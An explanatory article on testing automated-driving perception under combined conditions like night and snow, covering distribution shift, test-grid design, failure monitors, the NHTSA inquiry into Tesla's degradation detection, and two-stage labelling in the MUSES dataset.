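# Testing driving perception in combined conditions such as night and snow

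## Combined conditions, distribution shift and failure prediction

The perception system of an automated car turns camera images, sometimes together with radar or laser measurements, into a description of where the lane runs, what is standing or moving in it, and how far away it is. Engineers usually test such a system in one bad condition at a time, such as night, snow or fog, but real roads combine them. A combined-condition test measures how well the system describes a scene such as a snowy street after dark, and whether a second program, the monitor, gives a warning when the description is wrong. US Federal Highway Administration data for 2019–2023 link about 12% of crashes and 9% of traffic deaths to weather, according to *XWOD* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting objects in extreme weather. Presumably, nearly all of these involved a human at the wheel.

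### What night and snow do to a camera image

Take a pedestrian in a dark coat who is crossing an unlit road at night, in falling snow, 40 metres ahead of the car.

Darkness alone makes camera images noisier because less light reaches the sensor. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects N of them on average has a random error of about √N, and its signal-to-noise ratio is N/√N = √N. With a hundredth of the light, the ratio falls to a tenth. The camera can keep its shutter open longer, which blurs anything that moves, or amplify the signal, which also amplifies the noise. Headlights help within their beam but leave the rest of the road nearly black. Low beams point downward, so the image may show little more of a pedestrian than shoes and shins.

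In daytime snow there is plenty of light, but the flakes scatter it, which adds a pale haze over distant objects and dims the light coming from them. Contrast falls with distance d roughly as e^(−βd), where β grows with the density of the snowfall. Flakes close to the lens block parts of the scene or leave streaks across it. Snow on the ground covers the lane markings and kerbs that the software uses to locate the lane, and snow can also settle on the camera's window.

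When it snows at night, headlights make the snow harder to see through because they illuminate the flakes and some of that light returns directly to the camera as backscatter. Light from a lamp weakens with the square of the distance, so (leaving aside the shape of the beam) a flake 4 metres away receives (40/4)² = 100 times as much light per unit of area as a pedestrian's coat at 40 metres. Light reflected from the pedestrian also has to cross the snowfall twice, which reduces it by a factor of about e^(−2βd), where β is the extinction coefficient of the snowfall and d is the distance to the pedestrian. The camera therefore records bright specks over a dim, noisy background. An exposure short enough to keep the specks from saturating makes the pedestrian even harder to distinguish from the noise. Snow also covers the lane markings, and the parked cars or fences that might have shown where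 the road goes are outside the beam.

Night and snow do not necessarily make each other worse. Snow on the ground reflects street lighting, and a dark coat can stand out better against lit snow than against wet asphalt. The interaction is the part of the loss in a combined condition that the losses from its separate conditions do not account for. Only measurement can show how large it is and whether it increases or reduces the total loss.

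### Training distribution, shift and cells

A perception model learns from a set of correctly labeled images. Statisticians treat that set as a sample from a training distribution, p(x, y), which gives the probability of an image x occurring with correct labels y. If engineers collected all their images on clear days, an image of a snowy night has a probability close to zero under that distribution. Images from conditions that the training data covered are called in-distribution, and images from other conditions are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

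Whether an image is OOD therefore depends on the training set as much as on the image. Chen and colleagues' XWOD dataset contains 10,010 images of seven kinds of extreme weather. In one of its test procedures, a detector is trained on six kinds and tested on the seventh. A photograph of a snowy street is OOD for a detector trained without snow, but in-distribution for one trained on all seven kinds.

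The joint probability splits into two parts, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x). In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not, so the images look different but the right answer for any given image stays the same. For example, a person in falling snow should still be labelled as a person. This describes night and snow fairly well, but less well when the image is so poor that people cannot agree on the right answer. Chen and colleagues had annotators label only the objects they could confidently identify and leave out heavily obscured silhouettes, so the "correct" labels in their worst images partly reflect a rule about when to leave an object unlabelled. Weather also changes who is on the road. People make up 6% of the labelled objects in XWOD's snow images and 32% in its flood images, so comparing a detector's scores in snow and in floods partly compares its performance on cars with its performance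 on pedestrians.

A factor is an aspect of the surroundings that can vary, such as time of day or weather, and its levels are the values it can take. Each combination of one level from every factor is a cell in a grid. Two factors with two levels each, day or night and clear or snowing, give four cells. For a model trained only on clear days, a clear night and a snowy day are each a one-factor shift, while a snowy night is a two-factor shift because it differs in both time of day and weather. A combined condition is any cell that differs from the training conditions in two or more factors.

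The count depends on what is in the training set. If snowy days are added, a snowy night is only one factor away, even though no training image shows one. Each cell also covers a range of weather. "Snow" includes both light flurries and blizzards, and the cell's score averages over whatever mixture the testers happened to record.

### What the model puts out

An object detector draws a box around each object and gives it a class, such as "person", and a confidence between 0 and 1. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP). Each class has a curve of precision (the share of boxes that are right) against recall (the share of real objects found), traced by lowering the confidence cut-off. mAP is the area under this curve, averaged over the classes. In the common version, mAP50, a box is right if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

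Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, snowbank or person, to every pixel. Its score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, the intersection is the number of pixels labeled as that class in both the prediction and the ground truth, and the union is the number labeled as that class in at least one of them. mIoU is the average over classes of intersection divided by union.

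Panoptic segmentation labels every pixel and separates one person from the next. A predicted segment matches a true one if they overlap by more than half. Panoptic quality (PQ) is the sum of the overlaps of the matched pairs, divided by the number of pairs plus half the number of unmatched segments.

These scores are averages over many images and, for mAP, over many confidence cut-offs. A car uses a single cut-off, its operating threshold, at which it either detects a pedestrian 40 metres away or misses them.

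### Unfamiliar input, wrong output, misplaced confidence

A monitor runs while the car is driving, when no correct labels are available. It could be built to answer any of three questions, and whether its output is good can depend on the question.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tests whether an image is unlike the training data, regardless of whether the model's output is correct. Suppose a detector trained on clear days is given an image of a snowy night, and it draws a correct box around a pedestrian who is under a street lamp and wearing a reflective jacket. A monitor that flags the image as unfamiliar is right, but the flag is a false alarm if it is used to predict errors.

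Failure prediction estimates whether an output is wrong without access to the correct answer. For example, on a clear afternoon on an ordinary street, an object detector might miss a boy in front of the car who is half hidden by a parked van. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would not be expected to flag this failure, because nothing about the image is unusual.

Detectors often miss objects even in conditions they were trained on. Chen and colleagues trained a detector on all seven weather types in their image collection, including snow, and then tested it on new images from the same collection. In snow it found 32% of the labelled objects, although about 70% of the boxes it drew were right. In rain it found 62%. A shortage of snow images in training probably does not explain the low figure, because the collection has nearly twice as many images of snow as of rain. The objects were also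 visible, since annotators labelled only what they could recognise. The 32% covers six types of object, and most of the objects in the snow images are cars, so it does not show how often the detector misses pedestrians. The results are also broken down only by weather, so they do not show how much of the loss came from snow after dark.

Calibration is the agreement between a detector's stated confidence and the observed share of its outputs that are correct. Of a hundred boxes with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. If only 50 are correct on snowy nights, the detector is overconfident in that condition. Its confidence may still help identify likely errors, provided that boxes with higher confidence are correct more often than boxes with lower confidence. AUROC, a common score for failure predictors, depends only on this ordering. Conversely, a detector that gives every box a confidence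 of 0.7 and is right on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong boxes.

When a detector in a car misses an object, such as a boy behind a van, it draws no box, so there is no confidence score to check. Good calibration on the boxes it does draw is therefore not evidence about the objects it misses. A monitor meant to catch misses has to score the image, or some region of it, as well as the boxes.

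### The operational design domain and what a warning is for

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the maker designed a driving system to operate, including road types, speed range, region, weather and time of day. The maker chooses the ODD, but whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on the training data, so a snowy night can fall within the ODD even if the training set contains no images of one. Combined-condition tests are meant to expose this gap. An ODD that lists night driving and snow separately as permitted conditions also permits snowy nights by implication, whether or not anyone has tested the combination.

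A monitor's warning is useful only if the car or the driver can act on it. The mildest response is to slow down. Braking distance is v²/(2μg), where v is speed, g is gravitational acceleration and μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road. If μ is 0.25, which is plausible for packed snow, a car at 50 km/h needs about 39 metres to stop once the brakes are on. At 30 km/h it needs about 14, so it can travel about 26 metres before braking and still stop short of the pedestrian at 40 metres, which allows for a late detection.

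A car can hand over control only if the driver is ready and there are a few seconds to spare, and at 50 km/h it travels about 14 metres each second. A car without a driver has to stop itself if slowing down is not enough, and stopping in a live lane on a dark, snowy road risks a collision from behind. False alarms are therefore risky too. A monitor that treated every snowy night as a reason to stop would still not help the boy behind the van, and it would make the car useless for much of a northern winter.

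### A regulator's investigation of one such monitor

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has been investigating a warning system of this kind since October 2024. The system, called "degradation detection", is part of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only driver-assistance product that the driver must supervise constantly. It is supposed to recognise when the cameras can no longer see properly and alert the driver.

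NHTSA's investigation began with four reported crashes and covered nine, one of them fatal, when the agency closed the preliminary stage on 18 March 2026. According to the closing document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla's FSD system in the crashes reviewed either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In additional crashes identified in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so both perception and the monitor meant to detect degraded visibility failed. Tesla's analysis was that a later update to the degradation detection might have affected three of the nine crashes.

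The case is now an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage that can lead to a recall. It covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and adds six incidents, according to the opening document, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026). Nine crashes are enough to raise a concern, but they cannot be used to calculate the monitor's miss rate, because the list includes only drives that ended in a crash and there is no matching count of drives through glare or dust in which the alert came in time. The agency also believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting.

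NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, asks Tesla for much of what an outsider would need to judge the monitor. It requests the counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, the confidence threshold for each alert, and the time between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it and the driver getting an alert. It also asks why a 2024 update changed one alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on alert thresholds and on reducing false alarms. A timeline in Digital Trends' October article *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) lists the March upgrade as the latest step in the case, and no news of a recall or a closure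 had appeared by early December.

The crashes involved glare, fog and airborne dust, so they are better evidence about monitors than about snow or night. In its July letter, NHTSA also treats conditions separately. It asks how far away the system can detect objects in clear, well-lit conditions, in fog, in smoke and in glare, but not in any two of these together. The agency's definition of reduced visibility covers only conditions the vehicle cannot clear, and a footnote gives darkness as an example of something headlights may clear. That is reasonable on a dry night, but in falling snow the headlights also light up the flakes, which can obscure the view.

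## Choosing which conditions to combine

### From an ODD to factors and levels

Testers usually start from the written ODD. The British Standards Institution's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), a scheme for writing ODDs, divides the surroundings into scenery, environmental conditions and moving elements, and then into attributes such as road type, snowfall and illumination. Each attribute that might affect the cameras becomes a factor, and the values the ODD allows become its levels.

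BSI includes the ODD of the Capri project, which held an off-road trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The ODD allows light and moderate snow on one line and day and night on another, so it covers snowy nights. Counting "no snow" as a third snow level, the two factors give six combinations. A tester who starts from a clear day and changes one factor at a time reaches only four of them, and misses both kinds of snowy night. BSI concedes that a table can miss dependencies between attributes, and tells developers to consider weather attributes in combination, such as heavy rain with a strong breeze.

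Everyday words such as "snow" and "night" can cover more than one test condition. BSI lists snowfall and snow on the road separately, and a test should too, because on a clear night after a storm, snow hides the lane markings but no falling flakes reflect light into the camera. BSI also defines daytime as above 2,000 lux and night as below 1 lux, with "low ambient" light in between. A street-lit road typically gets several lux, so if the measurement includes light from the lamps, pedestrians under a street lamp and on an unlit road belong to different lighting levels.

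### What the ISO standards ask about combinations

BSI withdrew this scheme in March 2025. Its successor is ISO 34503, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) as *Road Vehicles* (2023), and BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) is a guide to applying it. The format in ISO 34503 allows conditional statements and relationships between attributes, so a maker can permit night driving and snow but exclude the two together. ISO also requires comparing the set of test scenarios with the ODD to analyse how much of the test space the scenarios cover, and says that testing outside the ODD is also important. The standard does not cover basic test procedures, so it does not specify how many snowy nights of testing are enough.

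A second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from systems that perceive or decide badly without having a fault in the usual sense. ISO (2022) defines a triggering condition as a condition of a scenario that sets off such behaviour, and notes that several conditions can build up gradually before the behaviour occurs. In one example, a car has a motorway assistant and a camera that watches the driver. The first triggering condition makes the assistant steer wrongly, and the second stops the camera from noticing that the driver is inattentive. Harm requires both conditions and an inattentive driver, so testing the two conditions separately would never produce it. The same reasoning applies to a perception model and its monitor, and favours testing cells in which both might fail at once.

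### The grid and the count of changes

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, give the grid a formal definition. They tested programs that steer a simulated car from camera images, rather than object detectors, but the grid works the same way for either. Their five factors are scene (rural or urban), season (four levels), weather (dry, rain or snow), time (day or night) and the other agents on the road (such as cars or animals). The environment is the Cartesian product of these sets,

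E = Scene × Season × Weather × Time × Agents,

which is the set of all cells. With two types of agent, that makes 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96 cells. The number of factors in which two cells differ is their Hamming distance, so a k-factor shift is a test cell at distance k from the training conditions.

If all the training images show rural, dry summer days with cars, the number of cells at distance k (those that differ from the training images in k factors) is the coefficient of x^k in (1 + x)³(1 + 3x)(1 + 2x). This is because a factor with n levels can stay the same in one way or change in n − 1 ways. The term (1 + x)³ covers the three factors with two levels.

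| Factors changed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 1 | 8 | 24 | 34 | 23 | 6 |

Of the 96 cells, 87 are combined conditions. A tester who changes only one factor at a time from the starting cell tests that cell and eight others, which leaves out all 87.

Mallak and Maalouf changed at most three factors at a time and used only cells their simulator could produce. For one model trained on this starting cell, their table lists 5 of the 8 one-factor shifts, 7 of the 24 two-factor shifts and 3 of the 34 three-factor shifts. The table includes snow only in daytime.

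The distance counts how many conditions change, not how difficult the changes are. Going from dry weather to drizzle counts the same as going from dry weather to a blizzard. In Mallak and Maalouf's experiments, some single changes reduced performance more than some sets of three changes.

### Impossible cells and correlated factors

Some of the 96 cells are impossible or too rare to matter. If snow falls only in winter where the car will drive, the tester can drop snow in the other three seasons, which removes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 cells and leaves 72. Checking weather records first helps the tester avoid dropping these cells in a place that has snowstorms in April.

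Striking out cells also limits what the test can measure. A snowy winter day differs from a dry summer day in both season and weather, and there is no snowy summer day to show the effect of snow alone. A dry winter day can show the effect of winter, with its bare trees and low sun, but in Mallak and Maalouf's table winter appears only with snow, so the two effects cannot be separated.

A tester could instead merge season and weather into one factor whose nine levels are the pairs that really occur. This changes how many factors separate some of the 72 cells from the starting condition. With separate factors, 7 cells differ from the start in one factor and 19 differ in two. After the merger, 11 differ in one and 27 in two. A snowy winter night, for example, goes from a three-factor shift to a two-factor shift, even though the images are the same. Scores for "two-factor shifts" from different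 studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies used the same factors.

Distance is also ambiguous when the training set covers several combinations of conditions. It can mean the number of factors that differ from the nearest training combination, or the number of individual conditions that appear nowhere in training. For a model trained on clear days, clear nights and snowy days, a snowy night is one change by the first count and none by the second. Mallak and Maalouf trained one model on rural days, rural nights and urban days, all in dry summer weather with cars. They list an urban night with animals as one change for this model, which fits the second count, though the nearest training combination differs in two factors. The first count is safer for testing combinations, because the second can be zero for a combination that is absent from the training set.

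### Severity within a level

BSI grades snowfall by how far a person can see: more than 1 km in light snow, 500 m to 1 km in moderate snow, and less than 500 m in heavy snow. For a pedestrian 40 metres away, these bands divide the loss of headlight light unevenly. Visibility V is roughly the distance over which the air removes 95% of a beam of light, so e^(−βV) = 0.05 and the extinction coefficient β ≈ 3/V. Over the 80 metres to the pedestrian and back, the fraction of light that remains is about e^(−240/V), which is 79% when V is 1 km, 62% at 500 m and 9% at 100 m.

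At this distance, light and moderate snow differ little, while heavy snow ranges from a minor hindrance to almost no visibility. A tester with money for only three levels would do better to merge light with moderate and split heavy in two. Recording the measured visibility with each image lets testers regroup the images later. Mallak and Maalouf list their coarse levels as a limitation and suggest finer, possibly continuous ones.

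Every extra level multiplies the grid. Splitting snow into two levels raises the five-factor count from 96 cells to 128.

### Which cells to test

Testing every cell is the most informative choice, and it is easily practical for day or night crossed with clear or snow. Larger grids soon require a lot of data. If a detector finds 60% of pedestrians, measuring that share to within about 5 percentage points takes 400 independent pedestrians, so 96 cells would take 38,400 labelled pedestrians. Adding traffic and road layout makes it impossible to run every possible scenario, as the industry standards association ASAM points out in its report *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*.

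**Exposure.** A tester can give each combination of conditions a share of the images equal to its share of real driving. ASAM intends its OpenODD format to let users quantify how often particular attribute values occur. However, when conditions are correlated, multiplying their individual frequencies gives the wrong frequency for the combination. Suppose a quarter of a fleet's driving is in winter, and snow falls during 8% of that driving and at no other time. Suppose also that 40% of winter driving is after dark, whether or not it is snowing, compared with 20% in the rest of the year. Snow then accounts for 2% of all driving and darkness for 25%. Multiplying them gives 0.5% for snowy nights, but the true share is 2% × 40% = 0.8%.

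Even so, only 80 of 10,000 test images would show a snowy night. With one pedestrian in each, the detector's 60% detection rate would have a margin of about 11 points either way. Recording enough images for every combination of conditions and applying the exposure weights when averaging is better. This works for a simple proportion, such as the share of pedestrians found, but not for mAP, which is calculated from a single ranking of all the boxes in the test set.

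**Expected harm.** ISO 21448 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For each cell, that suggests multiplying its exposure w by the detector's miss rate p and the average harm h from a miss. Nobody knows p before the test, so the tester needs to estimate it from a small pilot or guess it from single-condition results. For a fixed number of images, the estimate of total harm is most precise when each cell's share of the images is proportional to w·h·√(p(1 − p)).

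This formula still assigns more images to common conditions. If clear days make up 60% of driving with a miss rate of 5%, and snowy nights 0.8% with a miss rate of 40%, clear days get about 33 times as many images when h is the same for both. A miss is probably worse on packed snow, where braking takes longer, but it would have to be about 33 times worse for the two conditions to get equal numbers of images. A tester who wants a usable score for snowy nights should set a minimum number of images per cell, whatever the formula gives.

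Software testers, who face a similar problem with programs that have many settings, often use covering designs. The bibliography of ISO 21448 includes a report on combinatorial testing by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In a pairwise design, every pair of levels from two different factors appears in at least one test. The five-factor grid has 66 such pairs. Season and weather alone form 4 × 3 = 12 pairs, and each cell contains only one of them, so the design needs at least 12 cells, and 12 are enough to cover all 66 pairs.

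If snow falls only in winter, nine pairs of season and weather remain. Winter snow has to appear twice, once by day and once by night, so the minimum is ten cells. This set covers every possible pair:

| Scene | Season | Weather | Time | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural | Summer | Dry | Day | Cars |
| Urban | Summer | Rain | Night | Animals |
| Urban | Spring | Dry | Day | Animals |
| Rural | Spring | Rain | Night | Cars |
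| Rural | Autumn | Dry | Night | Animals |
| Urban | Autumn | Rain | Day | Cars |
| Urban | Winter | Dry | Night | Cars |
| Rural | Winter | Rain | Day | Animals |
| Rural | Winter | Snow | Night | Cars |
| Urban | Winter | Snow | Day | Animals |

Testing a pair of settings once works for software because many bugs are deterministic. If a program crashes whenever two settings coincide, a single run with both exposes the bug. But a detector on a snowy night misses some pedestrians and finds others, so a single image provides almost no information about its miss rate.

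Hundreds of images per cell would make the ten scores reliable, but would still not show how night affects a detector in snow, because the two snowy cells in the table differ in scene and agents as well as time. If the detector does worse in the rural one, the cause could be the darkness, the rural scene or the cars. Measuring the interaction between night and snow takes four cells with everything else held fixed, for instance dry day, dry night, snowy day and snowy night, all rural, in winter and with cars. The table contains only one of these. Pairwise designs are better suited to a quick first search for gross failures, such as a detector that returns no boxes at all. Complete blocks of four cells can then be used to test the pairs that look worst.

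In the full grid, the 33 cells within two changes of the training cell include every block of four that starts from it. Testing only these cells takes about a third of the work of testing all 96, but it leaves out combinations of three or more changes.

### Keeping training and test apart

Two neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, so if one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the detector can score well by remembering. The same can happen when the test shows a training street in a different condition, because a detector trained on that street in July may have learned which dark shape beside the road is a postbox. Mallak and Maalouf kept every scene used in training out of their OOD tests. For recorded images, the simplest method is to assign whole places to training or test before sorting the images by condition. A test street can appear both on a clear day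 and on a snowy night, which makes the comparison fairer, provided that neither recording is in the training set.

Location also becomes a factor when the test scenes come from another city. Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) released 600,000 ten-second traffic scenes in *Shifts*, recorded by the self-driving fleet of Yandex, a Russian technology company. The task is to predict where vehicles will go next from their tracked positions and a map, so it tests a later stage than perception. They divided the scenes by location and precipitation, trained on Moscow scenes without precipitation, used three other places as shifted data for development, and kept Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor for the final evaluation. Because the last two steps use different cities, a developer cannot tune a model to the cities in the final test.

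Dry scenes in the final shifted set have one change from training, the city, while scenes with rain, sleet or snow have two, the city and the weather. The published counts imply that at least 79% of the set's 9,939 scenes are dry, so its average score mostly reflects the change of city. The partition does not use time of day, so night does not count as a shift.

Malinin and colleagues left out Moscow's scenes with rain, sleet and snow, so their partition has no test in which only the weather changes. A drop in performance in Ann Arbor's snow could come from the snow, the city or both together. They also favoured scenes in which the fleet's predictor made mistakes, which makes the data harder but means that error rates on it don't represent ordinary driving. The missing test is easy to add, because every scene is tagged with its conditions and Malinin and colleagues supply tools for redrawing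 the partition. By subtraction, the evaluation portion alone holds 3,669 unused Moscow scenes with precipitation.

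## Recording and labelling real scenes in combined conditions

Once testers have chosen their cells, they need labelled images for them, but few public datasets were designed around a grid. *FogDrive* (2026), a paper on synthetic fog, reports that the makers of the standard datasets did not set out to control the weather in them. The survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) lists driving datasets with a tick for each condition they contain. Several widely used ones include night and rain, but fewer document fog, snow or glare. A dataset with ticks for both night and snow may contain no images of snow at night, so the list is only a starting point.

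*MUSES*, a dataset from ETH Zürich, has a grid of conditions. Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues (2024) recorded driving in Switzerland from November 2022 to July 2023 and chose 2,500 images to label pixel by pixel.

### The grid in MUSES

| Labelled images | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 500 | 333 | 334 | 333 |
| Night | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

MUSES has 750 images of fog, rain and snow at night, which are combined conditions for a model trained only on clear days. It also has images of clear days, clear nights and each kind of weather by day, which complete the four cells needed to measure how that weather interacts with night.

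A dataset with more scenarios can cover fewer combinations of conditions. The 25 scenarios in *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) cover four routes (campus, highway, residential and rural) in fog, rain, snow, direct sunlight, low light and no light, plus the campus route in ordinary light. The dataset lists snow and darkness as separate conditions, so a snowy night has no scenario of its own.

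Brödermann and colleagues split MUSES into 1,500 images for training, 250 for validation and 750 for testing, with the same mix of conditions in each split and no shared locations. The splits therefore contain about 150, 25 and 75 images of snowy nights, respectively. The test labels are private, and developers submit their models' output to a server for scoring.

The full training split includes about 150 images of snowy nights, so the snowy nights in the test split are not out of distribution for a model trained on it. Training only on the clear-day images would make both night and snow new to the model, but there are only about 300 of them. A model trained on a larger clear-weather dataset is probably the better choice. Its score on the clear days in MUSES shows how much Swiss roads and a different camera lower its performance without bad weather. Since this model was not trained on MUSES,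 the tester can also use all 1,750 images with public labels, about 175 of which show snowy nights.

### The sensors and the second drive

The recording car carried an ordinary camera, an event camera, a lidar, a radar and a positioning unit on its roof. An event camera registers changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures, so it works well in scenes that mix deep shadow and bright lamps. Lidar measures distance with its own laser light, so it does not need daylight. Radar is the least sensitive to weather, but it produces a coarse picture.

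Both cameras sat behind an acrylic window, which the team treated with a water-repellent coating and wiped regularly, but some images still show droplets. Nobody wipes the window of a car in ordinary use, so MUSES probably understates how often snow or dirt blocks the view. Obscured images are common in K-Radar, a Korean dataset of about 35,000 frames. *DinoRADE* (2026), a paper on combining radar and camera, estimates that weather partly obscures the camera image in 7,500 of those frames, heavily obscures it in 4,800 and blocks it completely in 4,900, together about half the dataset.

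The Swiss team also drove every bad-weather or night route again on a clear day. Annotators can use the second drive to see where the kerb runs under the snow and what is in the black area beside the road. It can't help them label anything that moves. The pedestrian in the dark coat was not there on the clear day, so they can find him only by using the other sensors and the neighbouring video frames.

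Those sensors also have limits. In the fog images, 22% of the labelled objects returned no lidar points, and 43% returned fewer than ten. Only 3.3% of lidar points in fog came from more than 40 metres away, compared with 8.6% in snow and 12.7% in clear weather, although the kind of road may account for some of that difference.

### Labelling each image twice

In the first stage, an annotator sees only the camera image and assigns each pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road, car or person. If the annotator cannot tell which class a pixel belongs to, they label it "unknown class". If the class is clear but the individual object is not, as at the blurred edge between two parked cars, they label it "unknown instance".

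In the second stage, the annotator also gets the lidar and event-camera data, the neighbouring frames, the clear-weather drive and enhanced versions of the image, and uses them to fill gaps and correct mistakes. A different annotator checks the labels after each stage. The method extends the one in *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021), where annotators also consulted a matching clear image and the video.

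The second stage raised the share of pixels with a valid label by 10.3%, to 78.5%. The final labels contain about 1.5 times as many separate objects as the first-stage labels. Some of the extra objects had been part of an undivided group of cars in the first-stage labels, and others had been missing.

Comparing the two versions also shows where the camera image was not enough. Pixels whose class changed between the stages, or stayed unknown, make up 10% of the daytime images and 44% of the night ones.

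Annotators who have seen a road in daylight might label what they expect instead of what is there. Brödermann and colleagues have some evidence against this. They trained one model on the first-stage labels and another on the final labels, then tested both on ACDC, which has its own labels. The model trained on the final labels reached 72.0 mIoU, and the other reached 70.0. If the added labels had been mostly guesswork, they would probably have made the model worse. The evidence is indirect, though, and ACDC's annotators worked in a similar way.

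All this took 11,827 hours, or 4.6 hours per image by the team's average. The true figure may be closer to five, because the times in their breakdown add up to 11,827 hours for only 2,347 images. An easy image took three hours and the hardest took eight hours and 40 minutes. The two stages took about the same time, so a team that skips the second roughly halves its hours. Checking accounts for nearly half of the time.

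Labelling enough images for a good pedestrian test would take a long time. The snow images in MUSES contain an average of 7.92 objects each. If 6% of those are people, as in XWOD's snow images, a test would need about 840 images to include the 400 pedestrians required for a reasonably precise detection rate. At five hours per image, labelling them would take about 4,200 hours.

A tester who only wants to know about pedestrians can avoid most of that by drawing boxes around people and leaving the other pixels unlabelled. Choosing images by looking for visible pedestrians would still leave out the ones who are hardest to see, so the images need to be selected another way. A tester can also place a dummy at a measured spot beside the road. Its position is then known however thick the snow is, but a few staged scenes cover little of the variety of real streets.

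### Objects that image-only labels leave out

With two sets of labels, researchers can measure what a cheaper test would have missed. Brödermann and colleagues trained a segmentation model on the final labels, using only camera images, and scored it against both sets.

| PQ of the same model | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Day | Night | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage labels | 57.9 | 57.2 | 57.0 | 52.4 | 58.3 | 51.7 | 58.0 |
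| Final labels | 48.8 | 46.5 | 45.4 | 42.2 | 49.4 | 39.4 | 46.9 |
| Difference | 9.1 | 10.7 | 11.6 | 10.2 | 8.9 | 12.3 | 11.1 |

The model is the same in both rows. PQ normally ignores pixels without a valid label, so the first-stage score leaves out many of the places where the model is most likely to be wrong. The second-stage score includes some of these places.

Most of the difference appears in every condition, including daytime, so bad weather is not the only cause. But the difference is larger at night, which distorts the comparison between conditions. The model scores 6.6 points lower at night than by day with the first-stage labels, and 10.0 points lower with the final labels. Labelling the test set from the images alone would therefore have understated the loss at night by about a third. The table has no separate figures for snowy nights, when annotators presumably had at least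 as much trouble as on clear ones.

Labelling objects from images alone can distort a detector's measured recall and precision, because annotators miss objects they can't see. Suppose a set of snowy night images contains 150 pedestrians, and annotators can make out 100 of them. If the detector finds 60 of those 100 and 5 of the other 50, its measured recall is 60%, but its true recall is 65/150, or 43%. The 5 detections of unlabelled pedestrians are correct, but they usually count as false alarms and so lower its measured precision.

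Khairy and Elias (2026), in *CADENet*, call this an evaluation ceiling. Their system cleans up bad-weather images before running a detector on them. They tested it on 1,327 images from DAWN, a dataset whose annotators worked from the degraded originals. After the clean-up, the detector found 101 more of the labelled objects but produced 199 more false positives. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose only from 0.7160 to 0.7166.

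Khairy and Elias argue that some of the extra false positives are real objects that the annotators could not see, and that the measured gain is therefore a lower bound. They show one such vehicle but did not relabel the images, so we don't know how many of the 199 are real objects. Some are probably errors that the clean-up introduced. MUSES is stronger evidence for the ceiling because its annotators went back and added what was missing.

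They also recommend recall, on the grounds that gaps in the labels do not affect it. Recall is reasonable for comparing two detectors on the same labelled objects, but the figure itself can still be wrong, as the example of the 150 pedestrians shows.

Marking a camera model down for missing something that only a lidar could detect could be seen as unfair. Brödermann and colleagues partly agree. They say a camera-only model should not be confident about pixels that annotators could label only with extra data, and they designed a score that does not penalise errors there if the model flags them as uncertain. Which labels to use depends on the purpose of the test. First-stage labels are suitable for testing how well a model uses the image it gets. The final labels are better for testing whether a car detects what is on the road, since a pedestrian is in just as much danger when the camera cannot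 see him.

The second set is essential for testing a monitor. If a pedestrian is invisible in the image and missing from the labels, the evaluation counts the detector's miss as a success and the monitor's correct alarm as a false one. The K-Radar frames with a completely blocked camera are also useful for testing monitors. They are of little help in comparing detectors, but any useful monitor should react to them.

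In MUSES, more than a fifth of all pixels have no valid label even in the final annotations. Testers should report this share for each combination of conditions, because a good score on a snowy night means less if annotators left half the image unlabelled.

### When the weather changes the road as well

A confound is something else that changes along with the condition under test, such as the type of road in MUSES. Its fog images contain 2.06 objects on average, while its rain images contain 12.13. Brödermann and colleagues explain that individual objects are harder to identify in fog, and that they encountered heavy fog mostly in rural areas, where there is less traffic. A difference in score between fog and rain therefore partly reflects the difference between country roads and busier ones.

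The small number of objects also makes the fog score unstable. The test split has about 175 fog images containing some 360 objects of all kinds, compared with about 2,100 objects in rain. PQ is an average over classes, so a class with very few objects counts as much as cars do. When Brödermann and colleagues added the event camera to their model, its PQ in fog rose by 2.9 points. The camera-only model had scored zero on motorcycles in fog, of which there were probably only a handful, and the new one scored 46.5. With 18 classes present, motorcycles alone account for 46.5/18 ≈ 2.6 of the 2.9 points.

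Distance is another confound. Labelled objects are on average 38 metres away in fog and 47 metres in clear weather, and 38 metres at night compared with 44 by day. At least part of the difference arises because annotators cannot identify distant objects in poor visibility. The objects they do label are closer and presumably easier to detect, which makes the loss look smaller than it is. The distances come from lidar, which fog degrades, so the fog figure is rough.

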